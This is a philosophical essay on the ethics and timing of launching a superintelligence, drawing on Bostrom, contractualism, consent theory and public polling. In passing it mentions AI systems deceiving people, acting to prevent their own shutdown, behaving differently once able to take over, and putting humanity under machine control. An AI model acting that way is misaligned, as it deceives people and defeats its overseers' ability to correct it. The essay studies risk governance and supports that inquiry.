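A developer can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom's second model compares the risk of catastrophe from launching with the risk of dying from ordinary causes while waiting. He assumes that each person has a constant 1 in 40 chance of ordinary death each year, to match the 40 years of life expectancy, and that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year. Under these assumptions, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds to the risk of ordinary death.

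Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ the rate after a successful one (about 0.0007), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should stop waiting once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to p*, and one that starts at 20% takes eight months. If the risk is already below p*, it is best to launch immediately.

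| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | forever |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
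| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but meaningfully. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Dario Amodei's estimates of 10% to 25% are in the part of the table where waits are short. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives no wait for a 10% risk and a wait of just under three years for a 25% risk.

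Bostrom then adds complications, and the best wait changes widely. When the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If people discount the future by 3% a year, so that distant centuries count for less, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it drops to zero, and if people are also averse to gambling with their lives, it rises to about 13 months. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the same steps take the wait from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

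His most realistic version separates the years before a superintelligence exists from any pause between building it and deploying it. Researchers learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he supposes that the risk then falls very fast for a few months, quite fast for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts months or a few years, and it is often worth hurrying to build the system so that the pause can begin.

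Bostrom also models safety testing during the pause. In this model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Researchers test it from time to time, and its probability of failing each test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios he tries, but by less than 4%. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

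So Bostrom gives the public a good reason to want tests, and a reason to want developers to act on the results. But under the policy he finds best, developers would sometimes launch a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which has not been shown to be safe in any ordinary sense. He and the defenders of the public's right disagree about such launches.

### Replies to Bostrom

The table overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths among the world's eight billion people in the first year of waiting. The real figure is 62 million. The model's average of 40 remaining years is about right, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most real deaths come late in life. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, using the real death rate of about 0.8% in the same formula lowers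 p* from 19% to about 6%. For a risk that starts at 20%, the best wait then grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

In the discussion after Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy life-years omits most of what people care about, such as their children's happiness, the survival of the world, or living in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favors launching later but concern for one's parents favors launching sooner, so the two may roughly cancel out.

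Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to leaving out future generations. He said that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but as Habryka pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

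Another participant calculated the effect of a little concern for future people, supposing that people now alive would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of what remains each year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. However, the sacrifice is not spread evenly. In Bostrom's model, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years and get none of the launch's benefits.

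The surgery comparison also leaves out some possible results. One commenter feared that powerful people would align a superintelligence to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever, which might be worse than death. Others asked why superintelligence was the only treatment considered, since ordinary medical research, or narrower AI systems that could never take over, might also slow ageing. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait. When he assumes that death rates plummet before the launch and discounts the future at a low rate, the best pause for a 20% risk in his first scenario rises from 1.3 years to about five.

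In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to have some personal interest in an early cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom does not recommend any policy. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, produce paperwork instead of safety, or become a permanent ban. He says a rule that permits deployment once a system meets a safety standard might in theory be better than a moratorium, but the standard could be hard to write precisely enough. This difficulty is a practical objection to a right to safety assurance, and it would remain even if his arithmetic were wrong.

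### Justifying a gamble to each person

In Bostrom's basic sums, a large enough gain to some people can make up for any loss to others. Rights are supposed to rule out such trade-offs. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to explain how in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the main statement of contractualism. On his view, an act must be permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person would have against the alternatives. We do not add different people's complaints together, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

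What counts as a person's complaint is less clear when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) examines this through a hypothetical case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them, and the government can produce only one type of vaccine.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each of them will have a paralysed leg for life.
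- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and what happens to one child has no bearing on what happens to another.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, who have a particular genotype and whose names the government knows.

The government should choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. Each of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would leave to die has a stronger complaint against it than any child has against Vaccine 1 for leaving her with a bad leg.

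The choice between the first and second vaccines divides contractualists. Those who judge ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, prefer Vaccine 2. A parent who thought only of her own child might well accept a tiny chance of death to spare the child from certain disability, and every other parent could reason the same way. Those who judge ex post, by how each person fares, point out that about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2 too, and that the chance of all million surviving is practically zero. These children lose as much as the doomed children would have lost, and it seems odd that their complaint should be weaker because nobody could identify them beforehand.

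Frick defends the ex ante view. A ban on everything that is bound to kill somebody would rule out much that nearly everyone wants, including air travel, since planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground who have never flown. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, raises this difficulty for contractualists in general. She concludes that many of their principles amount to adding up gains and losses under another name, and that the rest work only in a few unusual cases. Applied to ordinary risky conduct, those remaining principles run into the paralysis problem again, because they would forbid all action.

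The ex ante view also has problems. Suppose hospitals drew lots, killed the losers and used their organs to save a larger number of patients. Everybody might have a better chance of a long life, yet the scheme is plainly monstrous. Frick answers that a procedure with several stages must be justifiable at every stage, and once the lots have been drawn, the surgeon faces an identified person who is certain to die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different problem. We think that victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation, but if the odds were in a victim's favour beforehand, an ex ante contractualist has trouble explaining why anyone owes her anything. The article is about everyday practices, whereas launching a superintelligence is closer to Frick's vaccine cases, which are one-off choices on a huge scale.

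### The same gamble for two people

In the vaccine cases, every child faces the same prospects beforehand, but the prospects that AI offers vary greatly with age and health. Suppose that a system launched today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and five more years of safety work would reduce this to 2%. If the launch succeeds, everyone still alive gets a very long and healthy life. Ann, who is 20, has a 99.5% chance of surviving the next five years. Bernard, who is 80 and seriously ill, has a 5% chance.

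| | Chance of the long life if the launch is now | Chance if it is in five years | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 97.5% | up 7.5 points |
| Bernard | 90% | 4.9% | down 85.1 points |

Ann should want to wait and Bernard should want to launch. They agree about the risk, how quickly research will reduce it, and how good the future would be, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree because Ann would lose little by waiting, while Bernard would almost certainly die. More evidence about the system might change their estimates, but their interests would still differ.

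Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. He adds that if policy should give extra weight to the worst off, the best date for everyone moves earlier. One might object that Bernard, unlike Ann, has already had 80 years. Bostrom answers that a long life seems like enough mainly because old age is now often painful and lonely, which a successful launch would change. Even now, he notes, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

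An ex ante contractualist has to compare the two complaints, and Bernard's is much stronger. Even a billion people like Ann would not change this, because contractualism does not add their complaints together. Ann's complaint is stronger only if the risk of launching now is above about 49%. This will alarm anyone who turned to contractualism to protect the public from a reckless gamble, since it lets the complaint of the sickest person alive determine how soon AI is launched for everyone.

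The result depends on how large the benefits of launching are. Suppose the AI could cure Bernard's illness but not stop ageing, so that he would live ten more years instead of two, while Ann would live another 60 years with or without it. Compared with never launching, a 10% risk reduces her life expectancy by six years and increases his by seven. At 20%, she loses 12 years and he gains six. Above about 11%, she loses more than he gains. Public argument about AI is mostly about the size of the danger, but this comparison depends just as much on the size of the benefits, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

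Judging ex post doesn't help Ann. If the launch goes ahead and fails, everyone dies. If it is delayed when it would have succeeded, some 300 million people die during those five years, many of whom it might have saved. A contractualist who ignored probabilities would have to reject both options, because either could leave somebody dead. One who discounted each complaint by the chance that somebody will have it would compare a 10% chance of victims from launching with a 90% chance of victims from waiting, and would launch. This contractualist would consider one person's loss at a time, so it would not matter that a failed launch would kill the whole human race.

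### Would the exchange be fair?

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk. He allows others to override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A net benefit to society as a whole is not enough. Driving passes this test fairly well. A pedestrian puts up with the danger from other people's cars, but she also takes taxis, eats food that arrives by lorry, and may one day need an ambulance.

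An AI company's engineers expose a farmer in Bangladesh to a risk, and she exposes them to nothing comparable, so the arrangement could be fair to her only if she shares in the benefits. On Bostrom's figures, the benefits are so large that she would gain from almost any gamble, provided she received the treatment. His model assumes that everyone alive at launch receives it. If the company sold it at a price she couldn't afford, it would be risking her life for other people's benefit.

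Whether the system benefits someone also depends on the alternative. If Ann would otherwise live for 60 years, a 90% chance of living 1,400 years makes her much better off. But if waiting five years would have given her a 97.5% chance, the early launch makes her worse off. An equitable system would surely not expose her to a danger that a short delay could remove, unless someone like Bernard had a strong enough claim against the delay.

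Hansson's condition therefore gives the public a reason to ask for evidence even if the gamble is a good one. Nobody can tell whether a risk works to a person's advantage without some idea of how large it is and whether the benefits will reach her. A developer that relies on the benefits to justify the risk should be ready to provide evidence on both points.

### How much risk is too much?

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who finds a drawbridge starting to rise and offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing himself, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would decline for so trivial a reward, but a 1% risk might be acceptable if the passenger were bleeding to death. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability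 of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%. His reason, which resembles Bostrom's, is that AI might save humanity from other threats of extinction.

Aaronson's figure has a precedent in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites. Binder's calculation compares the danger of launching an advanced AI with the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk.

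A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in two and a half years. If launching the AI would immediately end all ordinary deaths, launching with the 2% risk would lead to no more expected deaths than waiting two and a half years to remove it. But cures take time to reach people, partly because regulators require trials of new drugs, so a real delay would lead to fewer deaths than this suggests. The comparison also excludes people not yet born.

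Häggström warns that a company may apply the 2% to a single release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98 to the power of n, which first falls below half after 35 releases, at 49.3%.

The risks would not be fully independent. If 34 similar models have done no harm, that is some evidence that the thirty-fifth is safe. The evidence is weaker if each model is more capable than the last, because a system able to take over might behave differently from those that could not. In any case, Aaronson defined his parameter as a limit on the total risk from continued AI development. If 35 equally risky releases are to stay within a 2% total, each can carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

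A total risk limit like this has to be shared among companies, and no company can keep to it alone. A developer that privately judges its own release to carry a one-in-1,700 risk doesn't know how much of the 2% its rivals have already used, or whether they calculated their own risks honestly. Somebody has to see everyone's evidence and add up the risks. This is another reason to make developers show their evidence to an outsider, even developers whose private judgement is excellent.

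Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits and far above any limit he would accept, though he does not state his own Faust parameter. He recognises that others will dispute this estimate, and he answers that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

### Failing to cure and putting in danger

So far we have treated Ann's complaint about being put in danger and Bernard's complaint about missing a cure as the same kind of complaint, but many people would say they are different. A factory owner who poisons a river has killed the people who die from drinking the water, but a chemist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure has not killed the patients who die that year. We have a claim that others not kill us, but usually not that they invent things for us. If so, a developer that launches a dangerous system may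 wrong Ann, while one that holds back does not wrong Bernard.

Some moral philosophers reject the distinction between killing and failing to save, because the victim is equally dead either way. For them, weighing the expected benefits and harms settles the matter, and Bostrom's calculation is at least the right kind. But even someone who accepts the distinction should hesitate to use it here, because the right to safety assurance lets the public stop a developer that wants to go ahead. Most of us would say that a gunman who keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre has killed the patient, not just failed to save him, because he blocked the rescue.

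The gunman is in the wrong partly because the surgeon would have done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the surgeon could reach the hospital in time only by driving through a crowd. A policeman who stopped the car would also block a rescue, but he would not wrong the patient, who had no claim to be saved at the crowd's expense. The philosopher Philippa Foot described a similar case, in which rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide find a man trapped on the road ahead. They may not drive over him, even though the five will drown. A public that stops a developer from endangering everyone is more like the policeman than the gunman.

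AI differs from the policeman's case in two ways. First, driving through a crowd is sure to injure someone, while launching an AI system only might. We let ambulances speed even though this puts pedestrians in some danger, but we would not let one set off if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone in town. Second, the people endangered by a launch also stand to benefit from it. Bernard is at risk like everyone else, and he would still choose to launch. Only people like Ann, for whom an early launch is worse than a later one, can complain of being endangered.

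How much this helps Ann depends on how much worse it is to endanger people than to fail to save them. If they wait, Bernard loses 85.1 points and Ann gains 7.5, so her complaint prevails only if endangering someone is more than 11 times as bad as failing to save them. That ratio is high but not absurd, since most people would refuse to run over the trapped man to save five, and many would still refuse if there were 12 people in the water. If the ratio is only five, Ann's complaint fails at a risk of 10% but prevails at 20%, where waiting would lose Bernard 75.1 points and gain her 17.5.

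The distinction can therefore preserve the right, but only if the right takes account of the size of the risk. Ann has a strong case against a launch whose risk is large or unmeasured when a few years of work would make it much safer. But once further testing reveals little, she is not entitled to demand near certainty while Bernard dies.

Bernard may not need the most dangerous system. Bostrom accepts that specialised systems, or uses short of full deployment, could bring medical breakthroughs before a superintelligence is launched. If they can cure Bernard, he loses little when the public insists on proof of safety for the system that could kill everyone. The public would then owe it to him not to delay the safer systems with checks designed for the dangerous one.

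## Must the public consent, and who counts as the public?

Ann and Bernard want opposite things, but both complain that nobody asked them. The driver in Häggström's taxi at least asked his passengers before trying to jump the gap. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people his company's models might put at risk.

People in Arizona made the same complaint about a much smaller experiment. In 2018, when Google was testing self-driving taxis in Chandler, some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tires. One car nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a man named O'Polka, whose wife told a reporter, "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think the O'Polkas were wronged even though the car missed.

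### Why informed consent does not carry over

Medicine has the strictest rule on consent. A surgeon has to explain an operation and its risks, and the patient may refuse for any reason or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this is unusual because it gives one person with no expertise a veto over the experts.

Informed consent works in medicine because an operation usually happens to one person. If one patient refuses a bypass, the surgeon can still operate on the next. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. A company cannot launch a superintelligence that affects only the people who consent to it.

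The company would therefore need everybody's agreement, which it would never get. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, and all of them decided independently, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%. A single person could block the launch for no good reason, or demand a huge payment for agreeing to it.

Sven Ove Hansson, who asked whether an exchange of risks is fair, saw a dilemma in requiring consent, and Häggström accepts it. If every person has a veto, the rule in effect prohibits any project that affects many people, and it would have prevented most of the technical progress that made the world richer. If people have anything less than a veto, some face the risk without agreeing to it, and Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for that. He also objected that consent lets people say only yes or no to a finished proposal.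 They might have preferred to help draft it, for instance by asking for the specialised medical systems that could cure Bernard more safely.

The closest precedent may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, because it too would affect practically everyone. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, raises two further difficulties with consent. Consent is valid only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, and even scientists are deeply uncertain about geoengineering. It must also be voluntary, which is hard to claim when she cannot opt out.

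A veto also favours Ann. Patients may refuse an operation but cannot force a surgeon to perform one, so a consent rule would let Ann block the launch without letting Bernard block the delay. Anyone who thinks it much worse to endanger people than to fail to save them may accept that. But Ann would prevail no matter how small the risk was and how many people were in Bernard's position. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) reject a veto of this kind for solar geoengineering. They argue that the consent of states and their citizens is not absolute and that others can override a refusal.

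Informing the public is easier than getting its consent, because a company can publish its test results without needing eight billion people to agree about them. A right to safety assurance is less demanding than a right to consent in that one person's refusal cannot block deployment. It can also be more demanding, because people can consent to something that has not been shown to be safe. For example, a doctor does not wrong a dying woman by giving her an untested drug that she has agreed to take.

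### Consent that nobody actually gave

Wong considers two substitutes for asking the public directly. One is implied consent, meaning agreement inferred from what people have done in similar situations. Perhaps people who drive, fly and live near chemical plants have already accepted a certain level of risk, and a technology that is no riskier needs no further permission. An AI company might add that millions of people use its products every day.

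But people who use a chatbot to draft a letter have not agreed to the launch of a superintelligence, and people who refuse to use chatbots face the same danger. Wong also notes that the method needs an objective measure of whether two risks are similar, and none exists when the probabilities are unknown. The method leaves the decision to whichever experts make the comparison. To use it honestly, an AI company would have to find a risk that people had knowingly accepted and show that its own system was no worse. It would need most of the evidence required under the right to safety assurance to do so.

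The other substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were, for example, rational and well informed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that an agreement nobody made could bind anyone. If your neighbour sells your car while you are on holiday, at a price you would have accepted, you still did not agree to the sale. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients according to what the patients would probably want, but only because the surgeons can neither ask nor wait, whereas an AI developer can usually wait at least until the next election.

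The choice of conditions also determines the answer. If they knew all the facts, Ann would refuse an early launch and Bernard would agree to it. If neither knew which of the two they were, they might both accept whatever gives the longer life on average, but then a theory of fairness would justify the decision and consent would add nothing. Wong makes this point about geoengineering, and he doubts that any set of conditions would suit people who disagree about what a good life is. For example, some people would welcome a life of 1,400 years, while others would no longer consider it human.

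A company that relied on hypothetical consent would at least have to publish the risks and benefits it was assuming and explain why someone in Ann's position would accept them, not just assert that any sensible person would.

### Consent through elected government

Democracies commonly avoid the veto by letting an elected government decide. Residents near a proposed airport do not each have to agree to it, but they can vote out the government that makes the decision. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whose work on geoengineering Wong discusses, at first wanted informed consent but later replaced it with a similar approach. On their revised view, a decision is legitimate if legitimate political institutions make it, represent everyone affected, and respect people's moral rights.

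Häggström thinks AI companies need a mandate from voters even if their systems turn out to be safe, because success would upend the labour market and most of the rest of society. He calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that neither condition held.

Under this account, an AI company must ask a government for permission, give voters and officials the evidence they need to judge the request, and accept the answer.

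The problem with relying on a majority vote is that it lets some people impose a risk on others. Suppose 60% of voters would accept a 10% risk of extinction for the sake of a very long life. The other 40% took part in a fair vote and lost. That is usually enough to justify building an airport, but it is less obviously enough when the decision may kill the people who voted against it. Morrow and his colleagues allow for this by requiring the decision to respect moral rights, but we then still need to know what rights people have against risk, which a vote cannot settle.

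### Living at somebody else's discretion

Maheshwari and Nyholm offer a different explanation of what was wrong in Chandler. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, which holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master might never interfere, but he could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave acts only with the master's permission. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, calls this domination. The powerful party can interfere at will and with impunity, and the weaker party has no control over that power.

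On this account, a risk is dominating when the people who impose it have power over those who bear it, those who bear it cannot easily escape, and nobody checks how the power is used. In Chandler, companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona because Arizona's rules were laxer, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm's other case comes from March 2020, when cleaning contractors sent janitors into Amazon offices that people infected with the coronavirus had used. Nobody told the janitors, although the company had informed and protected its technical staff. The janitors could have resigned, though not easily, but nobody could escape a risk that powerful AI posed to the whole planet.

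The account fits AI companies well. Dario Amodei may be sincere when he promises to take as long as necessary to be confident of safety, and his company may keep its word. But a kind master can make promises too, and Amodei's promise does not itself give the public any way to enforce it.

Domination also explains why the companion seems entitled to more than the man's private check of the pistol, a question that the right against risk left open. Because he checked before pulling the trigger, he did not gamble with her life. But her life still depended on whether he bothered to check, and she could do nothing about it. The same objection applies to a developer that tests in private, even if its tests are unbiased and its staff are not greedy, because everyone else's safety depends on their diligence.

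Compensation does not solve this problem, because people who receive it may be as dependent as before. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend that those at risk have a part in the decision, a chance to contest it, and institutions that check the people in charge. For an AI company, this would require an outside body with the power to block deployment and a place for objectors to take their case. Objectors would also need to see the evidence, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

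Critics will say that the account counts too many risks as domination. A man who throws a frisbee in the park puts strangers at slight risk, entirely at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that there may be some domination here, but other considerations, such as the benefits of the game, often outweigh it. Elsewhere in the same article they say that dominating risks are likely to be impermissible whatever their benefits. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for AI, whose benefits might be enormous. They would do better to say that the frisbee player does not act with impunity, because he must answer for it if he hits someone and the park can ban frisbees.

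A deeper limit is that domination concerns who makes the decision, and a legitimate decision-maker can still make an unsafe choice. If an accountable legislature licensed a system that nobody had tested, the company would dominate no one, but everybody would still be in danger. Republicans can therefore justify giving the public the authority to demand proof of safety, but they need a further argument to show that the public must use it.

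### Whose say?

American legislators who licensed OpenAI or Anthropic would represent about 4% of the people whom a catastrophe would kill. A farmer in Bangladesh would also be at risk, but she would have no say in the American licence.

Many writers on geoengineering appeal to the all-affected principle, which Wong states as the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in making it. Taken literally, it would give the farmer a voice in American AI policy. Robert Nozick thought the general idea absurd, because if four men propose to a woman, they do not get to vote on her answer, even though it will greatly affect all of them. The political theorist Frederick Whelan found the principle circular. We cannot tell whom a decision will affect until we know what it will be, and we cannot know that until somebody has decided who votes. Others would give a say only to people who must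 obey the resulting law, which would exclude the farmer, who need not obey American law.

These objections are weaker when the danger is extinction. Whelan's circle hardly arises, because we know beforehand that extinction would affect everybody. Nozick's suitors have no right to marry the woman, but the farmer presumably has a right not to be killed. And it would be strange to give a say to someone the American government might fine but not to someone it might allow a company to kill.

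The world's eight billion people have no way to vote together, and many governments that would claim to speak for their people were never elected. Even a worldwide vote might not favour caution. Bostrom expects the poor and the sick to prefer an earlier launch, though poor countries also tend to have younger populations, which is a reason to prefer a later one.

The farmer might benefit more from a right than from a vote. Babies have a right not to be poisoned, even though they cannot vote. The United States could similarly require a developer to show that its system is safe for everyone it could endanger, including foreigners, and to publish the evidence in full. The farmer would have no control over whether the Americans kept this requirement, so a republican would say she was still at their mercy, but she would be much safer than she is now.

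### People who do not exist yet

Nobody can ask future people for their consent, as Wong observes, and it is unclear whether they can even have a complaint. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in 1984 with the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Launching a superintelligence, or delaying it, would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way.

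Suppose a reckless AI launch in 2030 puts humanity permanently under the control of machines. Humanity is far worse off than it might have been, but life is still worth living. A woman born in 2230 cannot say that the launch made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

This problem affects the right to safety assurance less than it would affect a right against harm, since a developer can violate the right to assurance without making anybody worse off. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe the philosopher Rahul Kumar as holding that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian, even if he misses her, by failing to keep the risk within limits she is entitled to expect. Perhaps the woman born in 2230 was likewise entitled to expect that somebody had checked. Her complaint is still awkward, because she would not have existed if they had checked and then held back.

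Extinction is more puzzling still, because it leaves no later generation to complain at all. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why it might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

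She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaints. On her view, if everyone happily chose not to have children, the extinction that followed might wrong nobody. An AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, even though none of them could complain afterwards, just as a murderer wrongs a victim who can no longer complain.

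Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to Finneron-Burns's assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. They find a similar argument in Frick, the contractualist who discusses the three vaccines. If the objection succeeds, extinction is much worse than Finneron-Burns allows. But it is hard to say who holds the claim. A couple who decide against a fourth child do not seem to have wronged anyone, and it would be surprising if humanity as a whole could wrong people by not creating them when a couple cannot.

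Counting possible future people greatly increases the expected loss of life from an extinction risk. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate, based on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, compared with 8,000 if we count only the living. Häggström has nevertheless come to think this an impractical detour, because an AI that might kill you and your family by 2030 is reason enough to act. For a theory of rights, he is correct. Future generations may give governments another reason to be careful, but that reason gives no one a right to demand care, just as a rich man's reason to give to charity gives no particular charity a right to his money.

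### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the Duke of Sussex and five Nobel laureates. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

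The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are defensible, because a prohibition that lifts when someone meets a condition is a safety requirement unless the condition cannot be met, in which case it is a ban.

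The first condition requires assurance and the second consent, and one could be met without the other. Scientists might agree that a system was safe while the public still did not want it, perhaps because it would take their jobs. A defender of the right to safety assurance would then have no grounds to object to the launch, but the Statement would still forbid it. The Statement also applies earlier, to development rather than deployment. That may make the first condition harder to meet, if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

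### What Americans tell pollsters

The Institute released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a polling firm's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and read that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Some 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who said it should never be developed and 34% who said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

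Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo. In the poll, 16% favoured developing superhuman AI, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% fell into an ambiguous group. Bostrom's argument also appealed to many respondents, since 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI.

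Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI want stricter regulation. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because knowledge was measured partly by asking whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, with "yes" scored as correct. People who believe AI does these things will naturally be more alarmed by it.

In a second survey for the Institute, conducted in February 2026, 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it met a safety condition.

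AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In it, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. It is easy to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable, so voters also had to choose between policies.

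| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The survey's proposed ban was temporary, lasting until research proved the more powerful systems safe. That is close to what the right to safety assurance requires, and to what 82% had just endorsed. Voters preferred it to no regulation by a wide margin, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Most voters apparently want AI companies to be regulated, but have no fixed view about whether development must stop until safety is proven.

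Both institutes want the risks of AI to get more attention, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from people who had signed up for online surveys. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which was not part of a campaign, found that American adults had mixed views about the implications of AI. None of these polls included respondents in Bangladesh.

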